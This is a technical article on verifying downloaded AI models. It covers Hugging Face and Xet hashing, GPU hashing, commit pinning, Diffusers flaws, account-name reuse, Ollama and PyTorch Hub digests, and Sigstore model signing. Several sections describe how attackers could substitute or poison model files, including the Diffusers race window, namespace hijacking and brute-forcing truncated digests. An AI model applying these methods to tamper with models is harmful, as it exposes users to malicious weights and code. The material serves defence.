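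However, the draft for Hugging Face's protocol doesn't require this check. Clients must reject chunks with impossible declared sizes, but they only "SHOULD verify hashes when possible". In internet standards, "SHOULD" marks a recommendation that implementers may depart from for good reasons. A client that never compares a hash could therefore still conform to the draft, and each client's developers, including those of Hugging Face's own Python client, decide how much to check.

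Xet clients also can't use the tree to reject a bad chunk early. In the draft, the server's reply contains no chunk hashes or proofs, and Hugging Face's *Xet documentation* states that servers never send raw chunk hashes to clients. This protects the owners of private files, because a client can find a match only for a chunk it already has. But the client has to compute every chunk hash itself, and it can compare the result with the pinned file hash only when it has the whole file. A client that requests only part of a file can't check that part against the pin.

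Checking the xorbs as they arrive doesn't solve this problem, because the client learns each xorb's hash from the server, and the file hash is built from chunk hashes, not xorb hashes. A hostile server could therefore substitute its own xorb and supply a matching hash. The client would discover the substitution only when it computed the file hash at the end. A publisher who wanted clients to reject bad data earlier could distribute the leaf hashes separately, or publish an ordinary Merkle tree alongside the Xet file.

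A Xet file hash is different from the file's SHA-256 digest, which the draft keeps in a separate field that the uploading client fills in. Both appear as 64 hexadecimal characters, so a pin has to state which one it contains.

A pin that uses a Xet hash should also state how the hash is written. Xet reverses the order of the bytes within each group of eight when it converts a hash to text. In the draft's test example, the chunk hash of "Hello World!" begins with the bytes a29cfb08, but its Xet text form begins with d8d408e6. Someone who compares one form with the other will reject a good file and may then turn off the check.

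The SHA-256 digest is usually the better pin because it depends only on the file's bytes and standard tools can compute it. A Xet file hash also depends on the chunking rules, so the same file could get a different hash if Hugging Face changed them. Older programs can't use the Xet hash. Hugging Face's *Xet is on the Hub* describes a bridge that gives these programs a single address for each file, so they never handle chunks.

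### Hashing on a graphics processor

Large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), whose thousands of small cores can hash many chunks at once. Gan and Ghodsi built Sentry, a Python library that computes digests after a model has reached GPU memory. Sentry uses the signing system Sigstore to tie each digest to a developer's identity.

Sentry's threat model includes attackers on the network, a compromised hub, and anyone who alters the files on the user's disk. It assumes that the publisher and user run the signing and checking software securely, and that nobody has subverted the system that links keys to identities. It excludes tampering after the model reaches the GPU.

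Sentry divides the weights into blocks of 8 KiB and hashes each one in a single GPU thread. A second program combines the digests in pairs until only the root remains. A model's layers usually lie in separate areas of GPU memory, so Gan and Ghodsi tried three ways of reading them. Copying the layers into one continuous area took as much extra memory as the model itself (8.6 GB for GPT2-XL). Reading them in place with a lookup table took only 54 MB and was usually the fastest.

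The third method computes a separate digest for every layer, then combines the digests. When a developer fine-tunes a model, meaning trains an existing model further, most layers often stay unchanged. An auditor can compare the digests to see which layers differ from the original. Hashing each layer separately is slower, especially for models with many small layers, and it makes the signed record larger. For ResNet152, an image model with 932 layers, the record grows from 558 bytes to 294 KB.

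For datasets, Sentry uses lattice hashing, which adds digests together instead of hashing them in pairs. It treats each 64-byte digest as 32 numbers of 16 bits and adds the corresponding numbers, discarding any carry. The order of addition doesn't matter, which suits training because the software shuffles the examples. Sentry keeps a running total for each data provider and compares it with the signed total after the last batch. To remove an example from a dataset, the provider can simply subtract that example's digest. Order matters for models, so when Sentry uses lattice hashing for them, it includes each block's position in the hash.

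However, lattice hashing makes forgery easier. An attacker who can generate many versions of each poisoned example can search for a combination whose digests add up to the signed total, and the generalised birthday attack makes this search much faster than guessing. Folly, the Facebook library whose method Sentry follows, uses digests of at least 2,048 bytes to resist such attacks. With Sentry's 64-byte digests, the attack would take very roughly 2⁵⁰ steps against a dataset of tens of thousands of examples, which a well-funded attacker could probably manage. Sentry also can't compare the totals until the model has trained on every example, so if they don't match, the developer would have to discard that training.

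Gan and Ghodsi report that Sentry achieved speed-ups of up to 269 times for models and 180 times for datasets. The baseline for models was Python's hashlib running sequentially on a CPU, as in Sigstore. The 269-fold gain was for GPT2-XL with SHA-3, a hash function that runs slowly on ordinary processors. Modern CPUs have special instructions for SHA-256, so the gain with that function was only 1.1 to 30 times on the main test GPU, depending on the model and the method. It reached 52 times on an A100, a data-centre GPU.

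These comparisons also change both the hardware and the algorithm, because the GPU computes a tree hash while the CPU hashes one long stream. A tree hash that used all 64 of the test machine's CPU cores would have narrowed the gap. The 180-fold speedup covers only the time-critical part of checking a dataset. Loading, checking and preparing the data together became up to 27 times faster for a set of small images and 10 times faster for a set of texts.

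Sentry's greatest advantage may be that it hashes the copy of the weights that the model will use, so nobody can swap the file on disk between the check and the load. But the loader has to open the file before Sentry can check it, so if the file is a malicious pickle, the attacker's code may run before Sentry computes any digest. Sentry also covers only the weights, not the configuration or tokenizer files. A client should therefore check the downloaded files against a manifest first, and use Sentry for repeat checks.

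Spoczynski and Melara of Intel propose a similar system for Intel GPUs, which computes SHA-256 or SHA-384 digests and builds Merkle trees from them. Many models are too large for the memory of one GPU, a case that Gan and Ghodsi didn't test. To handle these models, the system loads one chunk, hashes it, frees the memory and continues with the next. Spoczynski and Melara also plan to add hardware attestation, in which the processor provides evidence that the checking program ran unaltered, but this depends on a future Intel technology.

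The paper's claim that its system cuts the time to verify a 100 GB model from minutes to seconds is plausible. Its figure of less than a millisecond per gigabyte can't include moving the data to the GPU, because each gigabyte takes about 31 milliseconds to transfer at the 32 GB per second the paper gives for that connection.

The system's example code for PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library, is less secure than the design. It computes the model's hash and marks the model as verified without comparing the hash with anything, unless the caller supplies keys for checking signatures. It then opens the file a second time to load it, which recreates the gap between checking and loading that the system is meant to remove.

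### Checkpoints that change during training

Tree hashing could help when weights change within minutes, as they did during the training of INTELLECT-2, a language model with 32 billion parameters. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes how volunteers' computers around the world generated answers with the current version of the model, and a central cluster used those answers to improve it. After each round of training, the cluster sent out a new checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, which relay servers passed on in pieces to the volunteers' computers. The 62 GB checkpoint took 14 minutes on average to reach them all.

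Each worker joins the pieces, computes the SHA-256 digest of the result and compares it with a reference digest from the cluster. Hashing at 1.5 GB per second takes about 41 seconds, which adds little to the download time. The check matters to the volunteers because the project penalises and removes workers that submit answers generated with the wrong weights.

If the digests differ, the worker discards the checkpoint and moves on to the next one. Jaghouar and colleagues decided against retrying because a second download would probably finish too late to be useful. The relays keep only the last five checkpoints, and the project usually rejects answers from outdated ones. A Merkle tree would make a retry faster because the worker could identify the bad piece as it arrived and download only that piece again. At the average speed of 590 megabits per second, replacing 64 MB takes less than a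 second.

The existing check doesn't protect workers against a hostile relay, because the cluster sends the reference digest through the relays along with the checkpoint, and a relay can replace both. Jaghouar and colleagues call the relays trusted, and if they are, the check is adequate for finding damaged or wrongly assembled files. Trusted validators also recompute parts of the workers' calculations. This would probably catch answers generated with altered weights before they affected the training, but the project would then punish the worker for the relay's tampering.

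A pin in the worker's software can't solve this, because the checkpoints don't exist yet when the volunteer installs the software. The cluster could instead sign each checkpoint's number and Merkle root, and the software could include the matching public key. Workers could then accept pieces from any relay or from one another. Jaghouar and colleagues considered letting workers exchange weights directly, which would have required checking each piece. They decided against it mainly because it would add complexity and reveal workers' network addresses to one another, exposing them to attacks that no digest can prevent.

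## What model hubs and download tools verify

Many Python programs download models from Hugging Face with the company's own client, huggingface_hub. The hub sends the client an identifier for each file, which for large files is the SHA-256 digest. The client uses this identifier to name the cached copy, but on its ordinary HTTP path it checks only the size of the downloaded file, not whether the bytes match the identifier.

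### One download from Hugging Face

Hugging Face repositories use Git, a version-control system that saves each version as a commit and gives it an identifier of 40 hexadecimal characters. To request a version, a user specifies a revision. This can be a commit identifier, which is fixed, or a branch or tag, which the repository's owner can move to another commit. If the user doesn't specify a revision, the client requests the branch called main.

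The client then gets a file in four steps:

1. It asks the hub for the file's metadata. The reply contains the commit that main currently refers to, the file's size, the address of its contents and an identifier called an ETag.
2. It reads the ETag. For a small file that Git stores directly, this is Git's own SHA-1 identifier. For a large file, it is the SHA-256 digest of the contents.
3. It looks in its cache for a blob with the ETag as its name. If it finds one, it links to that blob without hashing it.
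4. Otherwise, it downloads the contents to a temporary file, checks the size, renames the file to the ETag and links to it from a folder named after the commit.

The function that carries out the last step takes the ETag as an argument but never uses it. An older version of the client, shown in Hugging Face's *Source code for huggingface_hub.file_download*, already had the same size check, with an error message that gives "network issues" as the cause of a wrong size. The check was apparently meant to catch interrupted downloads, and it is adequate for that.

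A hostile mirror can get past a size check. If the mirror changes one byte of a 682 MB weight file, the size stays the same, so the client accepts the file and saves it under the genuine file's SHA-256 digest. The cache then holds altered weights under a name that suggests somebody checked them. The client also writes data to disk until the server stops sending, and only then compares the size, so a server can still fill the disk.

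Users can point the client at a mirror by changing one setting, the hub's address. The mirror then supplies the commit identifier, the ETag and the size as well as the file's contents.

The client uses SHA-256 mainly to avoid unnecessary downloads. If a user downloads a large file into an ordinary folder that already holds a copy, with no record of where that copy came from, the client hashes the copy and keeps it if the digest matches the ETag. Otherwise, it downloads the file again and doesn't hash the new copy.

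When the metadata request fails, the client uses a cached copy if it has one. This helps people who work offline, but it also lets an attacker who can block the connection keep a user of the `main` branch on an old version.

### What the Xet path adds

The ordinary download path does not support files larger than 50 GB. For these, and for most other large files when the hf_xet package is installed, the client uses Xet, the chunk-based storage system whose file hashes differ from SHA-256 digests. The client passes the Xet file hash and expected size to hf_xet, which downloads and joins the chunks. The Python client then moves the file into the cache without checking its hash or size, so any check has to happen inside hf_xet.

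Hugging Face's Xet protocol leaves hash checks to each client's developers. Its documented download steps require only that each group of chunks have the right decompressed length. The interface in *xet-client 1.5.2*, part of the same software as hf_xet, requires nothing more.

Hugging Face's xet-data 1.5.2 includes a function that recomputes the Xet hash of a file on disk. The code comments list checking downloaded files as one of its uses, but the Python client doesn't call it after a download. hf_xet may compare hashes while it joins the chunks, but neither the protocol nor the interface guarantees this check, so users shouldn't rely on it.

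Even a full hash comparison in hf_xet would protect users only against the storage servers and CDNs, because the client gets the Xet hash from the hub. A hostile hub could send the ETag of the genuine weights with the Xet hash of a different file. The client couldn't detect the mismatch from the hashes alone, because computing a file's SHA-256 digest requires the file. It would save the wrong file under the genuine weights' digest.

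Recent versions of the client can also save a listing of a commit's files to disk, with the path, size, SHA-256 digest and Xet hash of each large file. This listing is very close to a manifest, and the client uses it to avoid requesting each file's metadata separately from the hub. It would protect against a hostile server if the user could pin its digest and the client checked each file's hash against the listing.

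### Pinning a revision

Security guides often advise users to pass a full commit identifier instead of the branch name `main`. The advice is sound, but it protects against fewer attackers than many users probably assume.

A commit identifier could serve as a real pin. A Git commit is a short text containing the identifier of a directory listing, the identifiers of any earlier commits it builds on, and a message. The listing gives the name and identifier of each file and may refer to further listings. Each identifier is the SHA-1 hash of a short header followed by the object it refers to. Where a large file is replaced by a pointer file, the pointer contains the SHA-256 digest and size of the real contents. The commit identifier therefore fixes every byte of the release, much as a manifest's digest does.

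To check that files belong to a pinned commit, a client has to fetch the commit and its listings, recompute the hashes and compare the result with the pin. The Python client doesn't fetch the commit or its listings, so it can't recompute the identifier. It also doesn't compare the commit that the hub reports with the one the user requested. If the two differ, the client assumes the user requested a branch or tag, records the commit that the hub reported, and continues. A hostile hub can therefore ignore the pin and send any files, so pinning a revision with this client relies on the hub being honest.

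Pinning a commit is useful when the hub is honest, which is still the usual case. The publisher can move `main` to new weights without affecting users who have pinned the old commit. An intruder who steals the publisher's password can add commits or delete the repository, but can't change what an existing commit contains. Once the client has cached a pinned file, it returns that copy without contacting any server, but it doesn't hash the copy again.

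Users should pin all 40 characters of a commit identifier. The client treats a shortened identifier as a name whose target can change, and looks it up on the hub. A common short form has seven characters, or 28 bits, so somebody who took over the repository's name could make a new commit with the same seven characters in about 268 million tries. At a billion tries per second, that takes less than a second.

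The same 40-character commit identifier gives much better protection when the user downloads with Git itself. Git computes the identifier of each object from the bytes it receives, so a substituted commit or file would have the wrong identifier. Git LFS, the extension that fetches large files, compares each one with the SHA-256 digest in its pointer. The user has to check out the pinned commit explicitly, because a plain clone checks out whatever main refers to. Git LFS usually keeps a second copy of every large file, which for Kimi K3 would take another 1.56 TB of disk space. For models of ordinary size, though, using Git is probably the easiest way to check a download against a commit identifier.

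### Who could exploit SHA-1 collisions

SHA-1's weakness matters only to people who check commit identifiers, because an attacker who controls the server can get the Python client to accept altered files without a collision.

A dishonest publisher attacking Git would try to make two commits with the same identifier but different directory listings, one for harmless weights and one for harmful ones. The SHA-256 digests in the pointer files wouldn't prevent this, because the two commits would lead to different pointers. Leurent and Peyrin (2020) showed in *SHA-1 is a Shambles* how to find collisions between two files with different, freely chosen beginnings, and estimated that renting the graphics processors to do so would cost $45,000. The method needs random-looking bytes, which the publisher could hide in the commit messages.

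A Git repository stores only one object under each identifier, so an honest hub couldn't serve one version to an auditor and another to a customer. The publisher would also have to control a server or have help from someone who does. Since 2017, Git has used a version of SHA-1 that detects files produced by the known collision methods, and Git rejects those files.

An attacker who starts after an honest publisher has made the commit would still need to find a second preimage, so the practical danger is small. Git supports SHA-256 identifiers, which would remove this danger, but they have 64 characters, and the Python client treats only 40-character identifiers as fixed commits.

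### Checking the cache afterwards

Hugging Face's `hf cache verify` command also checks files already on disk. It fetches the list of files in a revision from the hub, recomputes the identifiers of the local copies, and reports any differences. It uses SHA-256 for large files and Git's SHA-1 identifier for small ones. Missing and extra files produce only a warning unless the user requests an error, so an unexpected Python program in the folder won't make the command fail by default.

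The command detects disk corruption, cached files that someone has altered, and wrong bytes from a CDN. It covers much of what the client doesn't check during the download, if the user runs it before loading the model.

However, the expected values come from the hub, so users can't rely on the command during a breach like the one in July 2026. *hf-fetch-model 0.9.3*, a downloader written in Rust by an outside developer, has the same limit. It computes each file's SHA-256 digest and compares it with the hub's metadata, but it has no independent source for the expected digest.

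A user can stop depending on the hub by keeping a manifest of the files' SHA-256 digests. The hub already publishes these digests for large files, so the user has to hash only the small ones. If the publisher provides digests elsewhere, the user can compare them with the manifest. Otherwise, the user has to trust the hub for the first download but can use the manifest to detect later changes. On most Linux systems, the standard `sha256sum` program can check a folder against the manifest.

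### trust_remote_code

The `trust_remote_code` setting is off by default, but the loading example for Kimi K3 turns it on. When it is on, the downloaded code has the same access to the computer as any other program the user runs.

The setting doesn't record which code the user agreed to run. Someone may read a repository's Python files on Monday, turn the setting on, and run different files on Tuesday because the publisher has updated the main branch. Fluid Attacks' *Race condition In diffusers* reproduces an error message that makes this mistake more likely. The message appears when Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image generators and similar models, refuses to run custom code. It directs the user to inspect the file on the main branch, which may change before the user starts the program again.

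A pinned commit solves this problem on an honest hub, but every repository involved needs its own pinned commit. In Transformers, Hugging Face's library for language models, a model's configuration can point to code in a different repository. The revision set for the weights doesn't apply to that repository, so Transformers has a separate setting, code_revision, for the code.

### The Diffusers flaws

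Two flaws in Diffusers let code run even though the user had left trust_remote_code off. Both were in the function that loads a pipeline, a set of models that work together, such as a text encoder and an image generator. A file called model_index.json lists the pipeline's parts and can name a Python class from the repository.

OSV's *CVE-2026-45804* (2026) describes a flaw in Diffusers before version 0.38.0. The library checked model_index.json and any custom code during the download, then loaded the pipeline from a cached folder whose contents could have changed. An attacker who owned a repository could serve a harmless model_index.json for the first request and replace it with one that named a malicious class before the second. The gap between the requests was about 0.3 seconds. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-45804* (2026), published in May, the call succeeded and returned a working pipeline,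 so the user would have had no reason to suspect anything. MITRE's *Diffusers* (2026), the official record, was published on 15 July and rates the severity at 7.5 out of 10 and the attack's complexity as high.

The owner of a repository on an honest hub can't see when a particular user makes the first request, so it is difficult to target that user but easier to catch any user who happens to be downloading. Suppose users start 100,000 fresh downloads of a popular pipeline each day, or about 1.2 per second. On average, 0.35 of them will be in the 0.3-second gap when the attacker switches the files. An attacker who switched to the malicious version and back once a minute for an hour would catch about 20 users. Others would see an unexpected request to trust custom code, which might reveal the attack.

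A full commit identifier would have prevented this attack on an honest hub, because both requests would have returned the same version, but a hostile hub could still have sent different files for the same commit. A client would have been safe in both cases if it had checked the files against its own manifest of the harmless version and loaded them from the checked folder.

The other flaw had a simpler cause. GitLab's *CVE-2026-44513* (2026) explains that Diffusers checked trust_remote_code in its download function, not when it loaded the code. Anything that bypassed the download function also bypassed the check. In one variant, the user loads a pipeline from one repository and custom code from another. Pinning the first repository doesn't pin the code in the second, for which Diffusers has a separate setting.

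Custom components in a local folder could also avoid the trust_remote_code check, so someone who verified a release and then loaded it from disk, as this procedure requires, could lose that protection. The manifest would still guarantee that the Python files were the pinned ones, but not that anyone had read them. If a model doesn't need custom code, leaving Python files out of the manifest is safer, because the client then never downloads them and the loader has no custom code to run even if its own check fails.

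### Reused account names

Hugging Face identifies a model repository by its owner's name and the model's name. If the owner deletes their account, someone else may be able to register the owner's name and create a repository with the same full name. Scripts that refer to the model by name will then download the new owner's files.

Researchers at Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat-research group, described this attack in *Model Namespace Reuse* (2025). They looked for models in Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry whose original owners had deleted their Hugging Face accounts. They registered the abandoned names and uploaded models that opened a connection back to the researchers. When they deployed these models through both services, they gained access to the environments where the models ran. Google has since begun scanning daily for models whose owners have disappeared.

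Transferring a repository to a new owner can lead to the same problem. The hub redirects requests for the old name, and the Python client follows the redirect so that existing scripts keep working. If the previous owner later deletes their account, a stranger can register the old name and replace the redirect with their own repository. Users whose scripts still use the old name get no warning of the transfer or the replacement.

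A full commit identifier protects users here. The hub is honest in this scenario, and the stranger's repository won't contain the pinned commit, so the client stops with an error. The stranger could upload a copy of the original history, but users would then get the original files. A repository name with a branch or tag doesn't protect users, because the stranger can create branches and tags with any name.

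### Ollama and PyTorch Hub

Other tools check digests in different places. Digregorio and colleagues compared model-sharing frameworks and hubs and concluded that most address security risks only partially and often leave the responsibility to the user. Their conclusion describes digest checks fairly well.

| Tool | What it compares | Source of the expected value |
|---|---|---|
| huggingface_hub, ordinary path | Size | Hub |
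| hf cache verify | SHA-256 or Git's SHA-1 | Hub |
| *hf-fetch-model 0.9.3* | SHA-256 | Hub |
| Git with Git LFS | SHA-1, then SHA-256 | User's commit identifier |
| Ollama | SHA-256 | Manifest from the registry |
| PyTorch Hub, if switched on | First digits of SHA-256 | File name in the program |

Ollama organises a model much like a container image. When a user requests a model by name and tag, Ollama downloads a manifest from its registry. The manifest lists the size and SHA-256 digest of each part, including the weights and the chat template. Ollama then downloads the parts, recomputes their digests, and deletes any part that doesn't match. This check protects users against faulty or hostile storage servers and catches much more than the Python client's size check.

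Ollama does not pin the manifest, so a hostile registry can replace the manifest and the parts together, as it can with CRI-O. The command that lists installed models shows the first 12 characters of each manifest's SHA-256 digest, and users can partly protect themselves by comparing these with a value they recorded earlier. Twelve characters carry 48 bits, so an attacker making a billion tries per second would need a little over three days to produce a matching manifest. Comparing the full digest, which Ollama's API provides, prevents this attack.

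PyTorch Hub, which distributes models for the PyTorch library, has a download function that can take the expected digest from the file's name. For example, one set of weights for the image classifier ResNet-50 is named resnet50-0676ba61.pth, and the eight characters before the extension are the start of the file's SHA-256 digest. If the calling program has this name in its source code, the expected value comes from the program rather than the server, as a pin should, but eight characters are too few to stop an attacker.

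Checking eight hexadecimal digits of a digest is enough to detect accidental damage, but an attacker can keep changing a malicious file until its digest begins with the expected eight. The chance of a match is about 63% after 4.3 billion tries and about 95% after 13 billion. A single processor core making 20 million tries per second would take three and a half minutes on average. A dishonest publisher who wanted two files with the same eight digits would need only around 65,000 tries, or a few milliseconds on the same core.

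The check is also off by default. Even when a program turns it on, PyTorch skips it without an error if the file name contains no digest, and it doesn't check files already in the cache. The function compares as many digits as the name contains, so the developers could fix the main weakness without changing the design by including all 64. This would give full protection against a hostile server but make the file name long.

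## Signed manifests and public logs

A pinned digest matches only one release. If the publisher corrects a tokenizer file, every user has to get a new digest by a route that the distribution server can't influence. A client that pins the publisher's public key avoids this work, because it accepts any release with a valid signature.

In exchange, the client trusts every signature that anyone makes with that key. It also loses the digest's narrow protection against rollback, and a hostile mirror can send it a different, validly signed model from the same publisher.

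A client can also pin an identity, such as an email address at a particular login provider. An outside service then certifies which key belonged to that identity when the publisher signed.

| | Pinned digest | Pinned public key | Pinned identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| New release | Needs a new pin | Passes if signed | Passes if signed |
| Old release sent as the latest | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| What an attacker needs in order to substitute files | Control of the route that delivers the digest | The private key | The account, its login provider or the certifying service |
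| Public trace of a forged signature | Not applicable | None | Log entry |

A client can combine signatures with pinning by using the signature to decide whether to accept a new release, then pinning the digest of the signed manifest until the next update. It should not pin the signature file, because signing the same model twice generally produces two different signature files.

### OpenSSF Model Signing

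Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, presented a standard format for signing a whole model. It comes from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group under the Linux Foundation. The accompanying program, model-signing, creates a signature in five steps:

1. It hashes every file in the model's folder. It can also hash sections of a large file separately.
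2. It lists the paths and digests in a manifest.
3. It writes the manifest as an in-toto statement. In-toto is a standard format for claims about files, in which a statement identifies its subjects by digest and gives the type of claim.
4. It signs the statement and puts the statement and signature together in an envelope, a small file in a format called DSSE.
5. It adds the material needed for verification, such as a certificate. The result is a Sigstore bundle, which the program saves as model.sig.

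The signature is detached, so it sits in a separate file and the model's own files don't change. To verify a model, the program checks the signature on the statement, hashes the local files and compares the results with the signed list. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) demonstrates this with a small IBM language model. The check succeeds after signing and fails once the user deletes config.json.

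Red Hat prefers a signed manifest to a separate signature for each file, because a user or a hostile server could combine correctly signed files from different releases. A client can hash a stream of any length, so it can check one signature over a whole package without loading the package into memory, although Red Hat argues otherwise.

An extra file makes verification fail, because the files on disk no longer match the signed list. So IBM's *Signature verification*, the instructions for its Granite models, tells users to make sure nobody has added, removed or modified any files. This check is stricter than the manifest check of *modelintegrity*.

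By default, the program leaves Git's own files out of the signature, and users can exclude other paths. *Add configurable exclusion of attestation files from model signatures* (Bean, 2025) proposed also excluding signature files and a file called claims.jsonl, so that people could add later statements about a model without invalidating its signature. The project's developers put the proposal on hold in April 2026 until they had a general rule for exclusions. Each exclusion also lets a hostile server add or change files under the excluded names, so a publisher should exclude only files that no loader reads.

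Signing only the weights leaves templates and other supporting files unprotected. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that depends on changes to these files, which developers often edit after signing the weights. Signing the whole release and verifying it when the model runs prevents the attack, but according to the paper, open model hubs rarely do this.

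The documentation for Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) describes each manifest entry as a path and a digest, with no size. The program also checks a folder that is already on disk. A hostile server can therefore fill the disk before verification begins, unless the download tool limits how much it accepts.

OMS lets a publisher sign with a bare private key, a self-signed certificate, a certificate from a public or company authority, a key stored on a hardware device, or Sigstore's keyless method, which is the default. Verification has no documented default, so the verifier has to choose the method and provide the expected key or identity.

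This requirement matters because, according to Red Hat, a bundle signed with a bare key also contains the public key. A client that took the key from the bundle would accept anybody's signature.

A hostile hub can also delete model.sig. If the client treats a model without a signature as an ordinary unsigned model, the attacker doesn't need to forge one. The client needs a locally stored rule that a particular publisher always signs its models. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper by the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), claims that signing "completely eliminated" the risk of a malicious distributor altering a model. The claim holds only for users who have such a rule and know whose signature to expect.

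### Keyless signing with Sigstore

With traditional signing, a publisher has to keep a private key secret for years and, if someone steals it, convince users to accept a new one. Sigstore, an open-source project that runs a free public signing service, reduces this problem by using a new key for each signature. Sigstore's *Overview* describes the process, which the user starts with a single command:

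1. The signing program creates a key pair in memory.
2. The signer logs in with an identity provider such as Google, GitHub or Microsoft, which issues a token confirming the login. An automated build system can get a token for itself instead.
3. The program sends the token and the public key to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority. Fulcio checks the token and returns a certificate that links the key to the identity. iximiuz Labs' *Lesson in Kubelings* puts the certificate's lifetime at about ten minutes.
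4. The program signs the statement and discards the private key.
5. It sends the digest, signature and certificate to Rekor, a public log to which Sigstore can add entries but from which it is not supposed to remove any. Rekor returns a timestamp and proof of the entry.

The certificate has usually expired by the time anyone downloads the model, so the client uses Rekor's timestamp to check that the publisher signed while the certificate was valid. Someone who stole the private key a day later couldn't use it, because Rekor would give any new signature a timestamp after the certificate expired.

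To verify the bundle, the client checks the signature with the key in the certificate, checks that Fulcio issued the certificate, compares the identity in the certificate with the expected one, and checks the proof from Rekor. It gets Sigstore's public keys through The Update Framework, which also lets Sigstore replace them.

Keyless signing changes which secrets need protecting. Sigstore's *Threat Model* lists what an attacker gains by controlling each part of the system. Someone who steals an account can sign anything that clients trust that account to sign. An attacker who controls the identity provider can do this for all of its accounts, and one who controls Fulcio can get certificates for any identity. Controlling Rekor alone is less useful, but it would let an attacker backdate a signature made with an expired certificate.

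Sigstore recommends two-factor authentication for every account used for signing, but the login protocol doesn't reveal whether an account has it, so neither Fulcio nor the user can enforce this. A large company with a well-protected hardware key may be safer signing with that key, but keyless signing is probably an improvement for a small research group that would otherwise keep a private key on a laptop.

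### Checking the signer's identity

Anyone with a Google or GitHub account can get a valid Sigstore signature for any file. In Red Hat's demonstration, a user downloads IBM's model, signs it as foo@example.com and verifies it successfully, although IBM had no part in signing it.

An attacker can sign altered weights using their own account. The signature will be mathematically correct, Fulcio will have issued the certificate, and Rekor will contain a genuine entry. The client can detect the problem only by comparing the signer's identity with the expected one. Without this comparison, it confirms only that somebody with an account signed the files.

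The client has to check the provider as well as the account name, because two providers can issue tokens for the same email address and one of them may not check who owns it. IBM tells Granite users to require both its signing address and its login service as the provider. According to a Sigstore blog post, anyone can run a copy of the system, so the client must also know which Sigstore service to trust. Sigstore's tools use the public one unless the user specifies another.

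Patterns make this check easier to get wrong. Cosign, Sigstore's general signing tool, can accept every identity that matches a pattern, which is convenient when a project has several build programs. But a pattern that only requires the identity to start with github.com/leplusorg would also match identities from an account called leplusorg-files, which a stranger could register. The blog post's example avoids this by including the full repository name and the slash after it.

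The user still has to learn the right identity from somewhere. Sigstore's *The Importance of Verification* advises publishers to list it in a place that only trusted people can change. The Python Software Foundation, for example, publishes a table with the release manager's email address and identity provider for each signed release of Python. If a model's page on a hub were the only source, someone who broke into the hub could replace the identity along with the model and its signature.

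### What a public log adds

Suppose an intruder takes over IBM's signing account and prepares an altered Granite model for one customer. The customer's client requires proof of a Rekor entry, so the intruder has to publish the altered model's digest and IBM's identity. IBM can then see a signature it didn't make. With a stolen ordinary key, the intruder could sign the model privately, and only the customer would receive any evidence.

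The public log would expose a model that a rogue insider released under the company's name, possibly after customers had started using it. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* presents the log as a way to stop such releases. The log entry contains a digest, not the weights, so the company would learn that an unexpected signature exists and when someone made it, but not what the model does or who received it.

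Rekor arranges its entries in a Merkle tree and regularly signs the root. A client can check that the log includes an entry without downloading the rest. For a log with a billion entries, the proof contains about 30 digests, or 960 bytes. If Rekor's operator changed or deleted an old entry, the new root would be inconsistent with the earlier signed one.

A dishonest operator could keep two versions of the log, one for the victim and one for everyone else, each of which would look correct by itself. To detect this, independent monitors have to compare the signed roots they receive. Publishers also have to search the log for their own identities, because Fulcio can't distinguish an authorised login from one made with a stolen password. Sigstore's *Security model* warns that misbehaviour by Rekor or Fulcio may go undetected if no third party monitors the logs.

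It is unclear how many publishers monitor the logs. *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025) reports very little mention of monitoring in interviews with Sigstore users, eight of whom used Rekor. People may monitor a log without mentioning it, but the paper describes this as notable because the system depends on monitoring.

Sigstore provides a monitoring program and has copied Rekor's data into a research dataset that is easier to search. According to *Threat Model*, the monitor looks for exact identities and supports only Rekor's most common type of entry. Sigstore's client may record model signatures under another type because they use an envelope, so a publisher should sign a test model and confirm that the monitor reports it.

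The log reduces privacy because it permanently publishes the signer's identity and the time of each signature. A company that signed every internal checkpoint would show competitors roughly when it did its work. It could run a private Sigstore service, but then outsiders couldn't inspect the log. OMS signatures made with ordinary keys or certificates don't need a log entry, so they also leave no public evidence.

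### Whether a published hash would be enough

Some developers consider signed manifests and public logs unnecessary for an open-weight release, because the publisher can just announce a hash. Mistral, a French AI company, has released models by posting a magnet link, a short text that identifies a set of files on the BitTorrent file-sharing network. The link contains the hash of a list of every file's name and size and the digests of the data, so it works much like a pinned manifest.

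A single hash can pin a model with many files, because the hash of a manifest covers every file the manifest lists. BitTorrent magnet links work this way, using SHA-1 in the original format and SHA-256 in a newer version. A version of the signing program described in *model transparency* can print one digest for a whole model folder.

Updates are a better reason to sign, because without signatures a publisher that releases twenty corrected versions would have to deliver twenty hashes by a trustworthy route. Ubuntu uses both hashes and signatures. It publishes a list of SHA-256 digests for its installation files and a separate signature on the list.

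The other good reason to sign files is that people often have trouble finding the right hash. A user may receive a model from a colleague, a company mirror or a disk carried into a network without internet access, years after the original announcement. In *Why Software Signing (Still) Matters*, Kalu and Davis (2025) argue that a registry's own security doesn't automatically protect files once they pass through mirrors, proxies and other hosts. A pinned hash also protects these files, but only for users who already have it. A signature can be distributed with the files, so these users need only the publisher's identity.

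For a single well-known release, a hash published in several independent places is enough, and more people will know how to check a hash than a signature. Signing becomes worthwhile when a publisher releases models regularly or when other organisations redistribute them.

### Adoption in 2025 and 2026

The signing program reached version 1.0 in April 2025. In *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) observed that hubs did not indicate whether an uploaded model matched the one its developers had trained. They called version 1.0 the first stable release, but the package listing for version 1.1.1, from October 2025, still classifies the program as alpha software.

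NVIDIA has the largest documented deployment. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. The catalogue displays a "Signed" badge, but to check the files, users must download the signature and a certificate and run the signing program themselves.

Users who follow NVIDIA's instructions download the certificate from the NGC service. Someone who controlled that service could supply a false certificate along with a false model, so users should keep a copy of the certificate or compare it with one obtained elsewhere. The badge also appears on a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1, where the signature shows that NVIDIA published the copy but doesn't establish that it matches Meta's original.

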